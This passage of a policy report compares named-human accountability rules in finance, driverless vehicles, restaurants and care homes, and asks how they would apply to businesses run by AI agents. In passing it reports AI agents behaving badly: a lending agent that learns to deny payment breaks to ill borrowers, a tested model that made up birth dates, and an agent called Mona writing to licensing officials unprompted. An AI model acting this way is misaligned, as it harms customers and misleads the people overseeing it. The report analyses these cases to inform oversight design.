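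The argument is weaker when many firms use the same model. Reed and colleagues note that agents with similar training may converge on the same strategy without any collusion. Five banks could then start refusing breaks in the same week, before any of them had a case to learn from, and each head of lending could truthfully say that their agent was behaving like everyone else's. This is one reason the Review concludes that supervision cannot continue firm by firm. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) emphasises this finding. The Review calls for the FCA to use its own AI agents to look for patterns across the industry. That would help find the harm sooner, though it would not settle which manager was to blame.

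Reed and colleagues suggest judging an agent by whether it performed at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. Firms already accept the risk that an employee may go rogue, and they would accept the same risk from an agent. A court could then hear evidence from experienced debt collectors about what they would have offered a borrower in hospital. The comparison works for one conversation but less well at scale, because a rogue employee might mistreat 30 borrowers in a month, while the agent mistreats every ill borrower who contacts the bank.

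### Named people for trading algorithms

Financial firms have let machines trade shares on their own for decades, and the rules there specify more precisely who is responsible. Technical standards that Britain inherited from the EU require somebody designated by senior management to authorise each trading algorithm before the firm uses it, and every substantial update. The firm sets limits on what the algorithm can trade. Staff monitor it in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds, and must be able to cancel all its open orders at once. The PRA expects a bank to identify which senior manager is responsible for algorithmic trading. Employees who approve algorithms, or check that they comply with the rules, are certified staff.

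These rules would improve the supervision of a lending agent, but they assume that its behaviour changes only when somebody installs an update. The agent in the example changed because it had learned from borrowers. A bank could instead define an update by its effects. If the share of ill borrowers who received a break fell by more than a fifth, say, the agent would stop making those decisions until the named person reauthorised it.

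Authorisation is also a poor substitute for a hard limit. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest. The trader could dismiss the warnings without reading them all, and no control rejected the whole order. Regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024. A responsible manager who had capped the size of an order would have prevented these sales without needing to understand the algorithm.

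### What the 2025–2026 reforms change

The government wants to halve the regime's burden on firms. It began consulting on changes to the law in July 2025, and the regulators have already changed the rules they control. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). For example, the FCA explains that if a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, the firm now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement. Previously the firm had to obtain approval within that time, so an unapproved stand-in can now stay longer.

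A second set of proposals followed on 22 October. EconoTimes reports that they would end certification for about 139,000 people and let banks, insurers and the largest other firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of seeking its approval. The firm would vet those candidates itself, and the duty of responsibility would still apply to them. The FCA expects firms to save £229.9 million a year, about 53 per cent of what the regime costs them.

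Financial Planning Today's *FCA and PRA confirm cuts to SMCR red tape* reports that the FCA already decides 94.7 per cent of applications within two months, although firms have complained that approval is slow. Reducing paperwork is a stronger argument for the cuts. But the FCA accepts that they could leave it with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* quotes lawyers who fear that unsuitable people will get through. Some respondents to HM Treasury worried that a firm's headquarters might press it to appoint somebody unsuitable. A bank that had handed most of its lending decisions to an AI agent would also find a compliant manager convenient.

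Two of the changes directly affect AI. The people who approve trading algorithms would no longer receive an annual certificate, although firms would still have to check their competence. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Services and Markets Bill*, the Bill would also repeal the statutory rules on statements of responsibilities and leave the regulators to write their own. Firms want to stop updating the statements for temporary changes, such as interim cover. That would save work, but the second step of the duty depends on knowing who was responsible at the time. If a bank moved its agent from marketing to arrears for a three-month trial, the regulator would want a record of who had taken charge of it.

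The Bill has passed the House of Lords and was at committee stage in the Commons in late November. The regulators are taking comments until 22 January 2027 and propose to start the new rules in the second half of that year. The regulators would keep the power to require particular firms to get approval before filling posts that normally need only a notification. They could reasonably use it for any firm that lets an AI agent make most of its decisions about customers.

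### How Australia does it

Australia already does without British-style approval. Its Financial Accountability Regime requires firms to register their "accountable persons" but lets them decide whether a candidate is suitable, much as the October proposals would let British banks do for some posts. The regime has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025.

The Australian Act is more specific about what reasonable steps include, such as proper controls, procedures for finding and fixing problems, and safeguards against inappropriate delegation. A head of lending in Sydney who let an AI agent decide who qualified for a payment break would therefore have to show what safeguard was in place, whereas in London the same manager would rely on the regulator's guidance about delegating to people.

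The penalties also differ, because the Act does not let regulators fine a manager merely for failing in these duties. They can disqualify the manager, and a manager who was knowingly involved in the firm's own breach can face a financial penalty. The firm must hold back at least 40 per cent of a senior manager's bonus for four years, unless the amount is small, and reduce the bonus if the manager fails in these duties. On a bonus of A$500,000, that puts at least A$200,000 at risk, which is more than Abarca paid. But the firm decides how much to deduct, and it may be reluctant to punish a manager for the actions of an agent that was making it money.

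## Who is the named human for a vehicle with no driver?

Financial regulators are extending existing rules to AI agents. Lawmakers could not do that for driverless vehicles, because road law places most duties on the driver. The German government noted in its 2021 autonomous driving bill, submitted to the Deutscher Bundestag, that EU vehicle approval rules had always assumed a person at the wheel. Germany and Britain have since created new roles for humans who do not drive, while California has placed most of the duties on companies.

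### Germany's technical supervisor

Since 2021 Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), has let vehicles operate without a driver in areas the authorities have approved. Every such vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a natural person who can switch off the self-driving system and approve manoeuvres. The law defines the supervisor by these two powers, so a person without them does not count as one, whereas a medical device firm's person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC) keeps the title even if the firm ignores their advice.

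The supervisor may work from a control room and does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. The detailed regulation, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires the supervisor to have a degree or technician's diploma in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. The supervisor also needs training from the vehicle's manufacturer, a driving licence for that class of vehicle and a satisfactory criminal record check. Anyone with more than three penalty points is ineligible. Assistants without a degree can do some of the work if they have three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. They must take the manufacturer's training every year and pass a practical test with simulated breakdowns.

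The vehicle's keeper, normally the company that runs the fleet, must appoint the supervisor, provide a suitable control room and report any change of supervisor immediately. If the keeper no longer has a qualified supervisor, the authority must revoke its approval and the vehicles must stay off the road. An AI agent could therefore manage a German taxi company but not supervise its vehicles. It could still decide how many vehicles each supervisor covers, because the regulation's section on supervisors sets no maximum.

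### When the vehicle requests help

Suppose a removal van is blocking a driverless minibus's lane, and the minibus can get past only by crossing a solid white line. It must not break a traffic rule on its own, so it stops in the safest place it can and turns on its hazard lights. The Act calls this the minimal-risk condition. The minibus then proposes crossing the line and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal, such as camera images.

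The supervisor must contact the passengers at once. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data let them assess the situation and crossing the line would not endanger traffic, so a supervisor whose picture has frozen must refuse. Before the minibus leaves the minimal-risk condition, the supervisor must also find out and record why it stopped and whether it needed to. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must take over driving manually until someone has repaired the defect.

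If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stay safely stopped. Passengers can also switch the system off, and the vehicle must stop if it loses its radio link. The keeper has to store the time of every approval and every command that reaches the vehicle from outside, so investigators don't have to rely on the supervisor's memory.

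The German rule makes visibility a condition of approval, which meets one of Reed and colleagues' tests for meaningful oversight. But most of the supervisor's duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, and a minibus that misclassifies a child as a bin bag will not send one.

### Who is liable in Germany

If the minibus hits a cyclist while crossing the line, the cyclist can claim against the keeper, who is strictly liable, or directly against the keeper's insurer. A technical fault does not normally excuse the keeper, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service. Because the vehicle was driving itself, the cap on compensation for injuries doubles to €10 million.

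The supervisor has to pay only if the cyclist proves that the supervisor was negligent. By contrast, German law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault. The insurer can try to recover its money from the manufacturer, but the research service warns that such claims often fail because a software fault is hard to prove without access to the system's data. A supervisor who approved the manoeuvre without looking could also be prosecuted for negligently causing an injury.

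Few supervisors have done this job remotely. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority told the research service on 27 April 2026 that no vehicle in the country had an operating permit for this level of automation. Many cities run trials, but the trial rules require a supervisor on site.

*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, proposes letting a company be the technical supervisor, with employees carrying out the tasks in its name. Bitkom argues that a general engineering degree does not show that somebody can work safely with a particular driving system, and that the present rule keeps out capable staff and makes large fleets harder to run.

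Bitkom is probably right about the degree, because deciding whether a minibus can safely pass a removal van takes a driver's judgement more than an engineer's. But the regulation already lets experienced assistants without degrees approve manoeuvres, so the qualification could change without removing the named human. If a company could be the supervisor, the authority would have a company's name on file and would have to work out after a crash who could have stopped the vehicle.

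### Britain's immunity for the person in the car

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving car as an individual who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not doing so, while an authorised self-driving feature is on. If the car runs a red light, the Act protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way it drove. The protection ends if the car properly warns them to take over and they do not respond in time. They also keep duties other than driving, such as having insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts.

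Responsibility for the red light moves to the "authorised self-driving entity", which is usually the manufacturer or developer. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains that this company must keep the vehicle within the safety rules throughout its working life. If the regulator finds that the car did something that would have been an offence had a human been driving, it can fine the company or order it to fix the problem or compensate the people affected.

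Some vehicles, such as a taxi with passengers only in the back, need no user-in-charge. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that these vehicles can carry only passengers or freight, or travel empty. They need both a self-driving entity and a licensed operator, which oversees the journeys and deals with breakdowns. One company may hold both roles. Neither the entity nor the operator has to be a human, which is why Bitkom cites the British operator as a model.

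### The individual who vouches for safety information

The Act provides for a named human only to take responsibility for the information that a self-driving entity or an operator gives the government. Ministers may require the entity or operator to nominate this individual, who must consent. Consent matters more here than in most of the posts described so far, because the individual risks prison.

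A company can commit an offence by giving false information about a vehicle's safety or by withholding safety information. A person convicted of the offence can be imprisoned for up to five years, and an aggravated offence covers cases in which someone dies or is seriously injured. The nominated individual can be guilty as well as the company. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing*, the individual has a due diligence defence if they can show that they took all reasonable precautions.

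The company's defence does not protect the nominated individual. Suppose an engineer deletes 30 near misses from a safety report. The company might escape conviction by proving that it had good procedures, but the individual would still have to prove that they had personally been careful. The person who vouches for a driverless taxi will have less protection than the head of a bank, because in banking the burden of proof is on the regulator.

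A senior manager can also be guilty if they consented to the company's offence or connived in it. The law is stricter on the nominated individual, because a prosecutor does not have to show that they knew the near misses had been left out.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows why Parliament concentrated on information. A human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's report to federal regulators left out the dragging. The company later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, but prosecutors did not charge any individual. Under the British Act, someone would have agreed beforehand to answer for that report, and so would have had a strong reason to check it against the full video of the crash.

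The nominated individual can more easily know what to check than a bank's head of lending can. They have to make sure that the company reports honestly what the driving system has already done and what its tests showed, without having to predict what it will do next. But the Act gives them no power to take unsafe vehicles off the road, so the fleet could still go out the morning after they report a dangerous fault.

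### What is in force in Britain

Most of this system is not yet operating, and the government aims to have all of it running in the second half of 2027. Its request for evidence on licensing, penalties and other details closed in March 2026. Its consultation on ten draft safety principles, based on the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver, closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that the government is also considering whether companies should keep key driving data for up to 39 months, which would help a nominated individual defend an old report.

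Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* describes the permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses as among the first significant parts of the Act to take effect. The government grants the permits, but Transport for London must consent to any service in London.

According to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), companies hoped to launch in London before the end of the year, and no fully autonomous passenger service had yet started in Europe. London could therefore have driverless taxis before the rules on nominated individuals exist. Unless a permit's conditions required a nominated individual, nobody would have to vouch personally for the company's safety reports.

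### California puts the duties on the company

Driverless cars have carried paying passengers in California for several years. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for testing and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. Both agencies deal with the company, which must train its remote staff but does not have to name one person responsible for the fleet.

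In September 2025, police officers in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because there was no driver to give it to. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must pass on to the DMV. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the DMV can investigate and restrict or suspend the company's permit.

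Companies must also run a phone line for emergency services and answer it within 30 seconds. If a fire chief electronically instructs them to keep vehicles out of a street, they have two minutes to direct their fleet away. Bitkom would like Germany to adopt California's rules on emergency services. Emergency crews need a quick answer more than they need a particular person to give it, and the Californian rules show that a regulator can require quick access to a human without specifying which one.

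The DMV can also seriously damage a company's business. It suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year. Shareholders bore most of the loss. The table compares the human roles under the three systems.

| | German technical supervisor | British user-in-charge | British nominated individual | Californian remote worker |
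|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A human whom the keeper reports to the authority | Whoever is in position to take control | A human who has consented | An employee or contractor whom the company chooses |
| Qualification | Engineering qualification, manufacturer's training and driving licence | Fit and licensed to drive | None in the Act | Mainly the company's training |
| Presence | Remote, but reachable by the vehicle | In the vehicle | None | Remote |
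| Power to stop the activity | Can switch the vehicle off | Can take over the driving | None in the Act | Depends on the company's system |
| Personal sanction | Must pay if negligent; ordinary criminal law | None for the car's driving, unless they ignore a warning to take over | Up to five years in prison, or more in the worst cases | Mostly falls on the company |

Germany's named human, the supervisor, has power but only ordinary legal exposure, while Britain's nominated individual has heavy legal exposure and no power. A fleet with both posts would be better covered than a fleet with only one, provided the supervisor could report faults to the nominated individual without going through management.

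### One human and forty cars

Waymo, the largest American operator, told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. That is one person for every 43 vehicles, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. About half of the assistants worked in the Philippines. Before it closed, Cruise reported one assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles. The Chinese company Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that one assistant covered about 20 vehicles and that the company was aiming for 30. All three figures come from the companies, which may count vehicles and staff differently.

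One person cannot drive 43 cars at once. In remote driving, which Germany has regulated separately since 2025, a person steers the vehicle from a distance. A Waymo assistant instead answers questions sent by the car. For example, the car may send pictures of a blocked street with a question about which lane is open, and it can reject an answer that conflicts with its sensor data. A second team handles crashes and calls from the police.

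The assistant therefore spends almost the whole day on cases that the software could not resolve. They see each street for a few seconds, without having driven down it, and then switch to a car somewhere else. According to investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, prompted an assistant in January 2026 to say whether a school bus had its warning signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

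Giving each assistant fewer cars would not necessarily have prevented that mistake. Uber's safety driver in Tempe, Arizona, had only one car to watch in 2018 and still failed to prevent a fatal crash. The number of cars matters more when many need help at once.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some sent a request for confirmation first. The requests came so close together that Waymo's remote assistants fell behind, and cars waiting for a reply blocked streets.

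If each of 3,000 cars needs one minute of help an hour, an average of 50 of the 70 assistants will be busy, which is manageable. But if one car in ten stops at a dark junction within the same few minutes, 70 people will receive 300 requests. A regulator that approves a ratio of cars to assistants should ask how long cars would wait on the worst day of the year, because average demand is a poor guide to that wait.

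### Could a shop, clinic or pharmacy copy this?

Under these laws, the human no longer drives but is still responsible for vouching for information and stopping the system. The same change would suit many AI-run businesses, but driverless vehicles have some advantages that shops lack.

One is approval by the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which checks a self-driving vehicle before it can operate and again before the manufacturer changes it. The authority can also demand access to the software. A supervisor who has never read the code can therefore rely on an outside check and the manufacturer's training. Nobody approved Mona before it ran the café in Stockholm, and Andon Labs could replace one company's model with another's without asking an authority. In a clinic, software that diagnoses patients usually needs certification as a medical device, but an AI agent that decides how long each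 appointment lasts normally does not.

The requirement that a named human vouch for information would be the easiest to transfer to businesses run by AI. A pharmacy board could require a nominated human to answer for a few statements, such as which model runs the shop, what it may buy or change without permission, and how it replied to each request for more staff. If that person risked prosecution over these statements, they would have a reason to keep the agent's log complete. But they would need direct access to the original messages, because otherwise they would only be vouching for the agent's own account of what it did.

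A statement must be precise before anyone can be guilty of falsifying it. Tests can disprove the claim that a car can cross a junction when the lights are out, but not the claim that "our AI manages the shop responsibly". The British offence would therefore rarely apply to a shop run by AI unless an approval process forced companies to make testable claims.

The ability to stop a vehicle safely is harder to copy in a business run by AI. A car can usually pull over in seconds, although Cruise's taxi did its worst damage while pulling over. A gift shop can close and lose an afternoon's sales, but the AI agent may already have ordered stock and written to 50 suppliers. The named human would therefore need to close the shop and cut off the agent's access to its bank account and email. A pharmacy that stops leaves patients without medicines, and a clinic may have someone halfway through a course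 of treatment. German law deals with a defective vehicle by having a human drive it. A pharmacy would similarly need people who could take over the rota and the ordering that day, so the owner could not dismiss every manager who knew how to do those jobs.

The biggest gap is that businesses have no assurance that an AI agent will ask for help when it reaches its limits. In Germany, a driverless vehicle must recognise the limits of its system, stop and alert the supervisor, and the authority checks that it can. When Andon Labs tested models on real online businesses, one kept asking for human help while another made up birth dates. A person supervising 40 shops might hear nothing from a reckless agent, while a cautious one would ask for help often.

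An owner could instead set the triggers in separate software that blocks the agent from writing to a public authority, cutting staff below a minimum or spending more than a fixed sum until the named human approves. These triggers would have stopped Mona's emails to the alcohol licensing officials, but they would have missed the cheap cold plate for the sandwiches unless the list also covered refrigeration.

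## Does requiring a named person make businesses safer or more honest?

Businesses with a qualified, named person tend to have better records than businesses without one. Researchers have found this pattern in American restaurants and English care homes. Company accounts also became more cautious after US law made top executives sign for them personally. It is much less clear that the named person causes the better records, because well-run businesses find it easier to fill such posts.

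### Certified managers and food poisoning

The best-known study, *Systematic Environmental Evaluations To Identify Food Safety Differences* (Hedberg, Smith and colleagues, 2006), compared 22 US restaurants that had caused outbreaks of food poisoning with 347 that had not. It found that 32 per cent of the outbreak restaurants had a certified kitchen manager, meaning one with a certificate from a food safety course, compared with 71 per cent of the others. This gives an odds ratio of 0.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.5. Because outbreaks are rare, this would mean that a certified manager cut the risk of an outbreak by about 80 per cent, if the two groups were otherwise alike.

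The two groups of restaurants were not alike, since sit-down restaurants made up 86 per cent of the outbreak group but only 56 per cent of the comparison group. The researchers also chose comparison restaurants that had no known outbreak in the past three years and no complaint of illness in the past year, which would have excluded some badly run places. They visited only 22 of the 107 restaurants with outbreaks, mainly because they had too few specialists. With so few outbreaks, they could not adjust for several differences at once.

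Certified managers may have taught safer food handling without keeping sick cooks at home. Investigators blamed workers touching food with bare hands in 7 of the 15 outbreaks at restaurants without a certified manager, but in none of the 7 at restaurants with one. They blamed an infected worker about as often in both groups. These numbers are so small that one more outbreak could have changed the pattern.

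The study still influenced policy. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose staff had helped carry it out, wrote to the Conference for Food Protection, which recommends changes to the model Food Code. CDC endorsed certification because of this result.

Later American studies mostly support it. *Certified kitchen managers* (Cates and colleagues, 2009) analysed 8,338 inspections of 4,461 restaurants in Iowa. Restaurants with a certified manager present during the inspection were less likely to have most types of critical violation, the kind most likely to make people ill. Brown's (2019) summary of CDC research reported that delis with a certified manager were more likely to keep their refrigerators cold enough.

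Inspection violations are an imperfect measure of whether a restaurant makes people ill. Hedberg and colleagues cite a Seattle study in which restaurants with outbreaks had received lower inspection scores beforehand, and a later Tennessee study that found no difference. A certified manager might therefore improve a restaurant's inspection results without preventing much illness.

*Risk Factor Violations Associated With Sporadic Salmonella Cases*, a smaller comparison of restaurants in Bloomington, Minnesota, looked at illness directly. Inspectors recorded a violation of the certified-manager rule at 10 of 24 restaurants where people with salmonella had eaten, and at 28 of 155 places in a routine survey (odds ratio 3.3, confidence interval 1.3 to 8.1). Some of the 24 restaurants may not have been the source of the illness, since people eat in many places in the days before they fall ill.

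A 2018 Food and Drug Administration report on roughly 800 fast-food and full-service restaurants found that the strongest predictor of safe practice was the restaurant's food safety management system, meaning its procedures, training and monitoring. This is a reason to doubt that the certificate itself matters most. It doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because a good manager may be the person who builds such a system. But a restaurant that hires a certified manager and leaves its procedures unchanged would probably benefit less than an odds ratio of 0.2 suggests.

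### How selection can mislead

Suppose that certifying a restaurant's manager has no effect on outbreaks. A state has 10,000 restaurants, half well run and half badly run. Each year, 1 per cent of the well-run restaurants and 5 per cent of the badly run ones have an outbreak. Careful owners like certificates, so 80 per cent of the well-run restaurants have a certified manager, compared with 30 per cent of the badly run ones.

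| | Restaurants with a certified manager | Outbreaks among them | Restaurants without one | Outbreaks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 4,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Badly run | 1,500 | 75 | 3,500 | 175 |
| All | 5,500 | 115 (2.1%) | 4,500 | 185 (4.1%) |

A researcher who could see only the bottom row would find an odds ratio of 0.5 and conclude that certified managers halve the risk of an outbreak. That ratio is at the upper end of the range that Hedberg and colleagues reported.

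Selection would have to be far stronger to produce the central estimate of 0.2. Even if badly run restaurants were ten times as likely to have an outbreak, and 90 per cent of well-run restaurants but only 20 per cent of badly run ones had a certified manager, selection alone would give an odds ratio of about 0.28, so some of the benefit may be real. But with only 22 outbreaks, the true odds ratio could easily be 0.5, which ordinary selection could fully explain.

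The problem is worse where the law already requires the post. In Bloomington, a restaurant without a certified manager was breaking a rule, and an owner who breaks one rule probably breaks others. Comparing law-abiding restaurants with rule-breaking ones does not show what would happen if the state dropped the requirement.

States have introduced the requirement at different times, so researchers could compare restaurants covered earlier with those covered later, as the staggered start of the UK senior managers regime allowed. Owners would have less influence over which group their restaurants were in.

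### Registered managers in English care homes

In England, a company that runs a care home must have a registered manager, someone in day-to-day charge whom the regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), has approved. CQC's *Scope of registration* lists what it checks, including character, health, experience and criminal record. One person may manage several homes if they can show they do it effectively. CQC can cancel a manager's registration, and can prosecute the manager as well as the company for some failures that cause avoidable harm.

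CQC's *The state of health care and adult social care in England* (2014) found that residential care homes that had lacked a registered manager for more than six months did worse than all the others on the five standards compared. Homes with a manager met the standard for care and welfare in 87 per cent of judgements, compared with 73 per cent for homes without one. For safeguarding, the figures were 85 and 71 per cent. Homes without a manager therefore failed each of these two standards about twice as often. The smallest gap among the five standards was 9 percentage points, for the suitability of staff.

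CQC described this only as a correlation, and some of its cases show how poor care can lead to a vacancy. At a home for people with dementia in East Anglia, inspectors found residents in wet beds and others calling for help and getting none. The owner removed the registered manager after CQC raised the problems. If finding a replacement had then taken seven months, the home would have counted as a bad home without a manager, although its care had become poor while it had one.

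A struggling home may also have trouble recruiting a manager, because few managers want to risk their own registration there. Or the owner may underpay both managers and carers, and the low pay may cause both the vacancies and the poor care.

CQC had a chance to learn more about the rule's effects when it began enforcing it. In 2013 Community Care reported that 3,030 of about 24,000 adult social care services had no registered manager. CQC planned to start with providers that had gone without one for at least two years, then turn to those without one for a year. Companies faced fixed penalties of up to £4,000. According to CQC's *Increase in registered managers since we announced plans to take tough action* (2014), 1,395 of the 2,439 services CQC targeted had appointed a manager within six months.

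CQC reported the results as a count of managers and applications. It could also have measured care at these services before and after they appointed managers, and compared them with services later in the queue. If care had improved first where enforcement began, that would have been much stronger evidence that managers improve care than the gap between homes with and without them. The campaign shows that modest fines on companies can fill a lot of posts quickly.

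Recent ratings are harder to interpret because CQC changed its rules. From October 2014, CQC would not normally rate a service above "requires improvement" if it had lacked a registered manager for more than six months without good reason. The Care Home Environment's *Skills for Care champions registered managers* cites workforce data showing that services with a manager in post have higher CQC scores. Part of that link would exist even if managers made no difference to residents, because the rule lowers the scores of homes without one.

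Many ratings are also old. Eichler (2026) reports that 5,429 of England's 13,475 care homes had not had a full inspection between the end of February 2021 and 1 March 2026. A home's rating may reflect the work of a manager who left years ago, so it is a poor guide to whether the current manager, or the lack of one, affects the quality of care.

Registered manager posts are still hard to fill. *Social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but challenges ahead* (Peart, 2026) reports that 6.2 per cent of all adult social care posts were vacant in 2025/26, the lowest rate in ten years. *The Registered Manager Problem Nobody Wants to Talk About* (Hughes, 2026) gives a rate of 11.4 per cent for registered managers. Hughes works for a recruitment firm and has an interest in the shortage, but the figure comes from the sector's workforce data. A company that wanted an AI agent to run its homes could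 cite these vacancies as a reason to relax the rule.

### Executives who sign the accounts

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 shows more clearly what personal penalties can do. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress required the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They declare that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the offence is wilful.

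The signature mainly made it harder for these executives to claim ignorance and raised the penalty for lying. It did not add a qualified person or bring anyone into the office, because the executives already ran their companies.

US companies' accounts became more cautious after certification began. *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) found that companies made less use of accounting estimates to raise their reported profits, and were quicker to record losses than gains.

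Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found a less encouraging pattern in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, which covered more than 8,000 companies between 1987 and 2005. A manager who wants a better profit figure can adjust an estimate, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay, or change the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring next year's sales forward. Adjusting estimates had become more common for years but declined after 2002, while changing the business became more common. Companies seem to have switched to a method that was easier to defend in court. A signature that covers only whether the accounts are true gives an executive no reason to avoid a harmful decision that the accounts report correctly.

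Neither study can isolate the effect of the signature. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to report on their internal controls. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had just collapsed, and prosecutors were pursuing executives more aggressively than usual. These changes affected listed companies at about the same time, so there was no obvious group of American companies that faced them without the certification requirement.

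Executives already had reason to fear being held responsible for false accounts before the Act. *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) traced 2,206 people whom US authorities had held responsible for false accounts since 1978, and found that 93 per cent had lost their jobs by the end of the proceedings.

Some researchers looked at share prices instead. In June 2002, shortly before the Act passed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of several hundred of the largest companies to swear by mid-August that their accounts were accurate. If investors thought the oaths were informative, share prices should have moved when executives signed or failed to sign. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found almost no reaction. Hirtle (2006) studied 42 banking groups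 and found that the shares of those that certified their accounts rose. Bank accounts are hard for outsiders to check, so investors may learn more from a bank's oath than from a supermarket's. Both studies measure what investors believed rather than whether executives were honest.

The fraud at HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, shows that requiring a signature can make an executive reluctant to approve false accounts, but does not always stop him or lead to a conviction. The finance chief, Weston Smith, testified that in August 2002 he had threatened to resign rather than certify false accounts. He signed them anyway, but went to the authorities the following March and later pleaded guilty. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had also signed, but he denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

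Fear can also discourage candour. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) studied companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak internal controls. Companies that had admitted the weakness beforehand were more likely to be sued and to lose managers than those that had not. One explanation is that executives who have reported a problem can no longer claim they did not know about it. Reed and colleagues worry that the same incentive could affect how closely firms choose to monitor an AI agent.

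### Skill, presence and fear

A named person might improve a business in three ways. They may have the *skill* to recognise a danger that an untrained owner would miss. Their *presence* may let them notice a problem and correct it on the spot. *Fear* of personal sanction may make them careful or lead them to refuse an order.

Most of the evidence mixes these mechanisms. The table shows which of them differ between the groups in each comparison.

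| Comparison | Skill | Presence | Fear of sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants with and without a certified manager | Differs | May differ | Probably similar |
| Care homes with and without a registered manager | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Company accounts before and after 2002 | Similar | Similar | Differs, along with much else |
| Pharmacies with a pharmacist on site or on video | Similar | Differs | Similar |

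The restaurant studies are mostly about skill, but knowledge alone is probably not enough. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Food Safety and Hygiene Training on Food Handlers* concludes that training helps, but not enough, and that support from supervisors is critical. A cook may know that soup has to cool quickly and still leave the pot on the stove at the end of a long shift.

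CDC's outbreak records offer some evidence that having the responsible person present helps. In *Environmental Antecedents of Foodborne Illness Outbreaks*, investigators of outbreaks between 2017 and 2019 named a lack of oversight of employees more often than any other underlying problem. It was especially common in outbreaks of norovirus, which sick workers often spread. But the investigators knew that customers had fallen ill, which may have made them quick to blame poor supervision, and they did not examine restaurants without outbreaks. The telepharmacy studies come closer to testing presence alone, and they found only modest differences that might have other causes.

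The evidence that fear of punishment changes executives' behavior comes mainly from company accounts. It suggests that executives pay attention to the exact statement they can be punished for, and perhaps less to the harm behind it. The 2020 evaluation of the UK senior managers regime adds little, because it recorded only opinions.

### What an AI could replace

The distinction matters for an AI-run business because an AI agent could supply much of the skill. A current model can explain how to cool soup safely and could probably pass a food manager's exam. If certified managers helped only through their skill, a café might lose little by dropping the certificate and relying on the agent.

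Sensors can replace a small part of what a manager does in person. A thermometer with an alarm would catch a warm refrigerator sooner than a manager who checks it twice a day. But only a human in the kitchen can notice that a cook looks ill, send them home and take over the cooking.

Rules that require a named person rely on fear of punishment, which an AI agent cannot supply. A developer can train the agent to be cautious, and an owner can restrict what it does, but neither is a threat of punishment, so a human still has to face that threat.

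In a restaurant with a good human manager, the same person knows how soup should cool, sees the pot on the stove and worries about losing their job. In an AI-run café, the agent would have the cooling rule, a barista would see the pot, and the worry would fall to a director who might never visit. The barista may not realize that the pot is dangerous, and the agent can't apply the rule to a pot it has no information about. Even a perfect study of human managers would not show whether requiring a named manager still helps when the role is split this way.

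Evidence from human-run businesses does not directly show whether requiring a named person makes AI-run businesses safer or more honest. No study yet compares AI-run businesses that have a named responsible human with similar ones that do not. Andon Labs' café and shop are single cases, and its test of fifteen online businesses compared AI models rather than forms of human responsibility.

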